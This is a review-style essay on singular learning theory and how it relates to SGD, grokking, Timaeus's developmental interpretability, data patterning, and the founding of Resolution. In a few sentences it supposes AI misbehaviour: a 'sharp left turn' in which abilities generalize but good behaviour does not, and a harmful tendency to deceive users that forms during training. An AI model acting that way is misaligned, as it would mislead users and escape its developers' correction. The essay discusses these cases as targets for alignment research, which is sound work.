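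The estimator did better on linear networks that multiply two matrices, for which theory gives the exact λ. The estimates followed the predicted curve as the rank of the matrices varied, but the fitted coefficients were 13 to 14 percent too low.

### Evidence from toy models

We have some reason to expect SGD to resemble Bayesian sampling. With a constant step size, the random batches keep the weights moving, and theorists often approximate this motion by a random walk like the one in the LLC estimator. But the batch noise is stronger in some directions than others, and a training run starts in one place and ends after a limited time, so it may never reach the region where the posterior has most of its mass.

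Lau and colleagues also found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy in ResNet18, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so SGD can't simply be drawing samples from it. At best, SGD samples from a posterior whose effective temperature depends on the training settings.

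In their study of superposition, Chen and colleagues examined both the posterior and SGD. Their network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The weights assign each input a point in the plane, and in many solutions these points form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves out one input, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. The hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. Representing the sixth input fixes three more parameters, two coordinates and a bias, and each adds 1/2 to λ. They sampled the posterior and confirmed the main transition between polygons that the free energy formula predicts as n grows.

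They then trained the same model by SGD. The loss fell in sudden drops between plateaus, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. They proposed that a Bayesian transition underlies every such transition in training. Both processes move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, but the Bayesian posterior does so as the data increase and SGD does so as training continues. Their paper also discusses a rival explanation as related work. In deep linear networks, gradient descent lingers near one saddle point of the loss after another, in order of decreasing loss and increasing complexity, which produces the same plateaus and drops without reference to a posterior.

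Other tests use grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes suddenly, after a long delay. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40 percent of the possible pairs, and 168 of them grokked. The hypothesis, borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, was that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped downward with a low R², which Lakkapragada counts as consistent with the hypothesis. This is a weak test of correlation across SGD runs. The formula as printed gives an upward slope for any positive temperature, and reaction rates also depend on the barrier between two states, which the study didn't measure. A repeat with 60 superposition models gave an upward slope with one method of detecting transitions and a downward slope with another, and Lakkapragada judged it inconclusive.

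Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report a clearer result in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with a squaring activation on the same task, using 100 random seeds. The LLC, estimated only from training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. They interpret this as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with lower λ. The amount of data is fixed throughout training, so the posterior is too. If the posterior favors the generalizing solution at the end of training, it did so from the start, and the delay comes entirely from the optimizer.

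Cullen and colleagues' formulas don't by themselves put the two solutions in this order. With 1,024 hidden units and addition modulo 53, as in the main experiment, the formula for the memorizing solution gives at most about 27,000, while the standard value for the generalizing solution is about 81,000. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the hidden layer as frozen, and a trained network that uses fewer distinct units would have a lower value. But the evidence for the ranking still comes from the estimates. A simple measure of total curvature tracked the LLC closely through the grokking phase and diverged from it only afterwards. Cullen and colleagues state that they haven't analyzed SGD's dynamics directly, so this too is a correlation along the path SGD takes, though a consistent one.

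Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, avoid the posterior altogether. They prove that for any trained weights close enough to a global minimum of the population loss, however one found them, the gap between population and training loss is with high probability at most

96 · √(2λLB/n)

plus terms for the size of the neighborhood and for chance. B is the largest possible loss, and L measures how fast the loss changes with the weights. This addresses Hoogland's worry about the kind of error the theory predicts, but the bound is very loose. With λ = 50, 10,000 samples, and L and B both equal to 1, it gives 9.6, although the loss can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 92 million samples.

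Muta and Imaizumi's proof also relies less on λ than their result suggests. It first derives the bound from the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions in which the loss curves. It then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is never smaller than the rank, so the bound that uses the rank is at least as tight. In their experiments, they set the weights by hand to solutions that output zero. Networks with a smooth activation roughly agreed with the theorem about the rank, while ReLU networks, which don't meet its assumptions, gave no clear support. These experiments test neither the posterior nor SGD.

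### The argument over neglected terms

The large-sample objection came up again in 2026 in the comments on the LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The post praised other branches of theory but said that an explanation of why SGD generalizes was far from established. A reader asked whether SLT hadn't already explained this, since simpler hypotheses fill more of weight space and SGD should find them first. Lucius Bushnaq replied that SLT covers a special case of Bayesian learning and doesn't show why neural networks have good priors.

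Daniel Murfet agreed that SLT doesn't explain why SGD generalizes, as he had in his exchange with Skalse. But he expects the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning to be smaller than it looks. He predicted that the relative posterior probabilities of regions will govern the statistics of SGD runs "to a significant degree", but said this work remains to be done.

A commenter who was working on a related proof with the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob objected that a limit of infinite data is the opposite of overparameterization. Murfet replied that much of the theory concerns the difference between the training loss and its average, which matters at any sample size. He argued that scientists routinely use asymptotic formulas successfully, and that only experiments can show when one applies. The commenter then offered a testable guess that, in most reasonable cases, networks already generalize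 correctly at sample sizes where the terms SLT neglects still outweigh the ones it keeps. The commenter held this view strongly for extremely wide networks and fairly strongly for mildly overparameterized ones, and invited Murfet to register the opposite guess.

In one of the commenter's examples, learning means keeping every setting of the weights whose outputs match the labels to within a fixed tolerance. The solutions then fill a solid region, and the loss is constant around nearly every point in it. λ is zero for all these solutions, so any preference for one function over another has to come from the constant term.

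Vaintrob raised related objections in an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that SLT is exact for a fixed network with enough data, but argues that the errors at finite n can be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The arithmetic above shows how this can happen. If two solutions fit equally well, the λ term outweighs the constants only when log n exceeds the difference in their constants divided by the difference in their λ. He concedes that this is a worst case and that such limits often work at smaller n in practice.

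Vaintrob also objects that exact singularities are fragile. Almost any small mismatch between the network and the truth removes them, so as n goes to infinity the theory would usually predict nearly regular behavior. Defenders can answer that a near-singularity acts like a real one at moderate n, as in the earlier example of a bell curve with mean w³. That answer works if small effects are clearly separated from large ones, and Vaintrob argues that they often aren't. His example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, fall off roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4 the hundredth value is still 16 percent of the first and the thousandth is 6 percent, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. According to Vaintrob, setting the smaller values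 to zero gives the wrong growth of free energy with n.

Vaintrob still values the experiments done under the name of SLT. He thinks they measure real quantities from statistical physics, such as how much the loss rises when noise disturbs the weights, and that these quantities don't depend on singularities. The polynomial estimates fit his view, since they were low in a model with no singularities.

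To help settle the argument over the neglected terms, researchers could take a network small enough to sample its posterior reliably, choose two solutions with nearly equal loss, and measure the posterior odds between them over a wide range of n, including the point where error on new data falls. If SLT's leading terms dominate there, most of the log odds should come from the difference in λ, calculated separately, times log n. If the commenter is right, most of the log odds will come from a constant that doesn't depend on n.

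For SGD, they could train thousands of networks at each of those sample sizes and count how many end in each region. If Murfet's prediction is right, those frequencies must follow the posterior odds as n changes, including at different learning rates and batch sizes once they adjust the temperature. The superposition model is a good place to start, because theorists already know λ for several of its polygons.

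## The case for alignment research and what Timaeus did with it

Hoogland's post ends by discussing scaling laws, the regular curves that describe how a model's loss falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. He hoped that SLT, combined with methods from the physics of phase transitions, would let theorists calculate these curves from first principles. A reader asked how that would help with alignment, since it seemed mostly useful for building more capable models. Hoogland replied that this was also his biggest uncertainty about the research agenda. He saw a definite risk, but thought the benefits of understanding networks far outweighed those of improving them for now.

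Hoogland argued that if singularities determine how networks generalize, researchers need to understand only a few isolated points of the loss landscape, not the whole space, which has billions of dimensions. He also suggested that sudden changes in behavior during training may be changes in the local geometry of the loss, which researchers could learn to anticipate. One feared change of this kind is the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behavior doesn't.

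### A few points of the loss landscape

The hope of studying only a few points depends on most of the posterior being near singular points. Skalse rejected this assumption in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, describing a random walk on a non-analytic loss with a singular point where valleys meet. The walk comes near that point more often than it comes near any other single point, but spends most of its time elsewhere. An analytic version of the loss is flatter around the singular point, so a walk can get stuck there.

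The crossing in a²b² shows roughly how large the effect is. When a and b range from −1 to 1, the weights that a million samples can't rule out are roughly those with a loss below one in a million. About 42 percent of these weights lie in the central square where a and b are both smaller than 0.1 in size, which covers only 1 percent of the area. For the non-analytic loss min(a², b²), which has the same two valleys, the figure is about 10 percent and doesn't rise with more data. The region around the crossing therefore contains far more than its share of these weights, but even with a million samples most of them lie elsewhere. In a case like a²b⁴, the lowest λ holds along a whole line, so there is no isolated point to study.

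Another gap is that the λ at a point determines the expected error on data from the same source as the training data, while alignment researchers mostly worry about unfamiliar situations. Two solutions with the same loss and λ can still act differently in those situations.

The suggestion about sudden changes needs fewer assumptions. It requires only that a network's LLC changes when the network starts to work differently, not that a low λ goes with simple functions. But predicting a change is harder than detecting one, because using the free energy formula to predict a switch requires the loss and λ of the solution the network will switch to, and an LLC estimate describes only its current solution.

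### Whether the risk is worth taking

Murfet, replying to the same reader, conceded more to the objection. He said a theory of scaling might help engineers make loss fall faster with size, or get the same abilities from smaller systems. He noted that thermodynamics wasn't needed to build steam engines, but helped improve them once they became too complicated for tinkering. He still favored going ahead, because in his view we know enough to build AGI (AI with human-level general abilities) but not enough to align it, and so have to take some risks. He added that someone who expects engineering alone to stall before AGI should probably think theory does more harm than good.

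The conclusion doesn't follow from those two premises alone. Even if engineers can reach AGI without SLT, the theory could bring it sooner and leave less time for alignment. The fact that nobody knows how to align AGI supports alignment research in general, but not this program in particular. Murfet would also have to show that SLT speeds up alignment more than capabilities.

Hoogland's partial answer was that some features of intelligence may arise for fundamental reasons in any sufficiently capable learner. If the features that matter for alignment are among them, a general theory of learning could describe them in a way that stays true as systems grow. If they aren't, he thought, people would have to get lucky. He also said that SLT is not yet a theory of deep learning and might meet fundamental obstacles. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he used the steam engine for the opposite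 purpose, arguing that engineers needed a science of steam to prevent disasters. The history supports both uses, so it can't settle the objection.

### Timaeus and the stages of training

The program that followed, developmental interpretability, studies a network's training the way a biologist studies the growth of an embryo. Researchers save copies of the network during training, estimate the LLC of each, and use changes in the estimates to divide training into stages. They then look for the internal structure that formed in each stage.

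In October 2023 Murfet, Hoogland and two colleagues announced Timaeus, an organization to pursue this work, funded by a $142,000 grant. They hoped that detecting and understanding phase transitions would lead to tests that prevent dangerous capabilities and values from developing. The best criticism they knew of was that nobody yet knew how common such transitions were, or whether they were a good target for alignment. They also acknowledged that the work might speed up capabilities, and promised to set up procedures for handling that risk.

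A month later, in his exchange with Skalse, Murfet said he valued SLT for "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure" rather than for explaining the generalization puzzle. Skalse agreed that the theory would probably be useful for the first purpose. Murfet's position made the program less dependent on Hoogland's chain of reasoning, but it also meant giving up the hope of studying only a few points, which had rested on singularities explaining generalization.

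In February 2024, Timaeus reported its first results on its two main uncertainties: whether SLT is useful in deep learning, and whether structure forms in phase transitions. The team could estimate the LLC accurately in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. It had also found stages in the training of two small transformers. One had 50,000 parameters and solved linear regression problems. The other was a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

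Some of the stage boundaries did not show up in the loss. The team found five stages in the language model and linked them to patterns in the text, from pairs of adjacent tokens to induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier (predicting "cat" after "the cat ... the"). But the transitions were not always fast when measured in training steps, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages". That is a retreat from the original idea, and it makes the method less useful as a warning, because a slow change is harder to recognize as it happens.

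Researchers already knew how to look for induction. For the method to matter for alignment, someone would have to show that a structure behind a harmful tendency, such as deceiving users, forms in its own stage of training, and that the LLC reveals that stage early enough for developers to act.

A later experiment on linear regression, which Timaeus described in a progress report in early 2025, comes closer to an alignment concern. Each prompt contains examples of a linear rule, which the transformer has to apply to a new input. Transformers trained on only a few rules memorized them, while those trained on many learned ridge regression, a standard method that works for rules they have never seen. With numbers in between, the transformer learned ridge regression first and later replaced it with memorization. The estimated LLC of the memorizing solution rose with the number of rules, which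 fits the free energy formula's trade-off between accuracy and complexity. If larger models behave the same way, a developer who tests a model halfway through training can't assume that a general solution will last until training ends.

The team also refined the LLC to show where structure forms. To measure one attention head, researchers freeze all other weights and see how the loss changes as that head's weights vary. They can also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code. In the small language model, these estimates separated heads that came to handle induction from heads that match brackets, and heads specialized in code from those specialized in ordinary prose. The same work uncovered a multigram circuit, a group of heads that together predict common token patterns, including some with gaps. Researchers can use a refined LLC to choose which head to examine and on what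 data, but they can't tell from a single number what the head computes. An alignment team would still need other tools to decide whether a newly formed structure is dangerous.

By early 2025 Timaeus had run its estimators on models with billions of parameters and found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Timaeus's approach, developmental interpretability, among six orientations in research on the inner workings of networks.

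### From training data to behavior

Timaeus later justified its research by noting that developers align models mainly by choosing training data. They collect examples of good answers, or judgments about which of two answers is better, and hope the model learns the intended values. Timaeus wants to understand how training data lead to a model's behavior. The data shape the geometry of the loss, which guides learning and so determines which internal structures form. Those structures determine how the model behaves on new kinds of input.

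Some of these steps are better established than others. Data certainly shape the loss, because the loss is an average over the data. The idea that the geometry around trained weights reveals the algorithm they carry out is a hypothesis, which Murfet and a colleague call Structural Bayesianism. A network's weights determine its output on every input, but researchers have to predict its behavior from the few structural features they measure. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), the position paper that sets out the rationale, acknowledges that the connection between internal structure and generalization "remains to be mathematically clarified".

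### Choosing data to choose an algorithm

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this reasoning backward: they start from the internal structure they want and work out which training data would produce it. Let μ be a list of measurements of the network's structure, such as refined LLCs, and h the weight that each kind of data gets in training. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh,

where the entries of χ, called susceptibilities, give the effect of each kind of data on each measurement. To find the smallest change in the data that produces a wanted change in structure, they invert the equation:

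dh = χ† dμ.

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of an inverse when χ isn't a square matrix.

They can estimate χ without retraining the network. They sample weights near the trained ones, as in LLC estimation, and record both how the loss changes when one head's weights vary and how well the network predicts a particular token. The susceptibility of that head to that token is minus the covariance between the two.

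Their first test used the 3-million-parameter language model. One of the main patterns in χ linked repeated sequences in the text to the heads that perform induction. Wang and Murfet retrained the model, counting the tokens that scored strongly on this pattern zero, one, two or four times, with four random seeds for each setting. At zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At two and four, they formed earlier, and models at four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This shows that the measurements can identify data that matter for the circuit. It is weaker evidence that the method is useful, because anyone who knows what induction is would expect it to disappear along with the repeated sequences. The result also gives a concrete example of the capabilities objection, since the procedure that suppressed an ability could also make it develop sooner.

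A second experiment, on sequences of parentheses, is closer to the alignment problem. A small transformer has to decide whether a sequence is correctly nested. Wang and Murfet's training data leave out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of left and right parentheses, such as "))((". A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just checking that the numbers are equal. Only the omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because a network that just counts accepts them all.

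When two solutions fit equally well, the leading terms of the free energy favor the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They added examples of each kind to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
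|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" examples | raise the LLC of nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" examples | raise the LLC of counting | fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both rules give the same answer on every added example, yet the additions changed which rule the networks learned. Because Wang and Murfet intervened on the data, this is better evidence that the theory is relevant to SGD than a correlation along a training run. The results match the theory only partly. The "almost equal" examples worked through a different mechanism than intended, perhaps because the equations hold only for very small changes. The results also test the direction of the effect more than its size. By the formula, raising one solution's λ by 1 divides its odds by n. If the mean accuracy roughly reflects the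 share of networks that check nesting, the odds in the last row rose by a factor of about 2.2. With 10,000 samples, a change in λ of less than 0.1 would produce that increase.

The strongest effect was also in the unwanted direction: all 100 networks trained on "almost nested" examples learned to count. Steering toward correct nesting still left the average accuracy near one half. The researchers also began with trained networks of both kinds, which they could tell apart by testing them on the omitted sequences. A developer worried about a hidden harmful tendency may have neither an example of it nor a test that exposes it. Wang and Murfet list small models, simple tasks and the heavy computation needed to estimate susceptibilities as limitations, and say that the link between their measurements and safety properties needs further study.

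### Inputs unlike the training data

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, lists shifts in the input as one way alignment can fail, because a model can do well in training and act unsafely elsewhere. Watanabe's main theorems don't cover this case. *From SLT to AIT* explains that standard SLT assumes all data come independently from a single source.

A small example shows how much depends on that assumption. If the model f(x) = a + b · max(x, 0), with normally distributed noise, is trained only on negative x, the weight b has no effect on the loss. λ is then 1/2, and after 10,000 samples the expected excess error on new negative inputs is 0.00005. But the data contain no information about b, so the same flat direction that lowers λ makes the output on positive inputs unpredictable. If b has a standard normal prior, its effect on the output at x = 2 has a standard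 deviation of 2, no matter how many samples the learner has seen.

When a reader of Hoogland's post asked for theorems on such shifts, another commenter pointed to two papers that Watanabe had co-written on covariate shift, in which the input distribution changes but the rule connecting inputs to outputs stays the same. The first proves an upper bound on the Bayesian generalization error for large samples. Its main finding is that lower-order terms, which are negligible when the input distribution stays the same, become important when it changes. The second reports experiments on models that the classical theory doesn't cover, and the results support the bound. Both papers are about error under a known kind of shift, and neither shows that a network keeps the goal its developers intended.

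Hoogland agreed that existing work concerned data from the same source as the training data. A later comment announced that there was now a theorem, but left open whether it counts as part of SLT. This is probably the bound on total prediction error in *From SLT to AIT*. A limit on the total doesn't determine when the errors occur. If the limit is 10,000 bits and the learner used almost none of them in training, the learner could still lose one bit on each of nearly 10,000 unfamiliar inputs. That is a weak assurance for a system whose first serious mistake might be irreversible.

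### Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to launch a larger nonprofit, Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and the founding team includes Murfet and Hoogland. The founders first called it Sequent but renamed it two weeks later after discovering a startup with the same name. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the technique at the center of Watanabe's proof.

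Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution in July, and that the funder's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than 1,100 times the grant that started Timaeus, though only part of it will go to SLT.

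SLT is part of learning theory, one of five areas that Resolution is considering. The others are scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check), heuristic arguments about what models know, game theory, and the study of the personas that models adopt. The founders say that any of these bets could fail. They expect SLT to provide "the knobs", meaning when and where to intervene in training, and scalable oversight to provide the settings, meaning what behavior to aim for. One proposed oversight method has AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Game theory may show that such a debate is safe once the debaters have found their best strategies, but that helps only if training can reach those strategies, which is a question for learning theory.

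This is a narrower role than Hoogland's post had suggested, and it fits the evidence better. In the parentheses experiment, the researchers found a way to influence what the network learned, but they had to specify that correct nesting was the goal. The founders also say they aim to prove guarantees of safe behavior only for training methods under stated assumptions, not for neural networks themselves. As for the reader's worry about capabilities, they plan to review each piece of work for possible misuse and publish openly by default.
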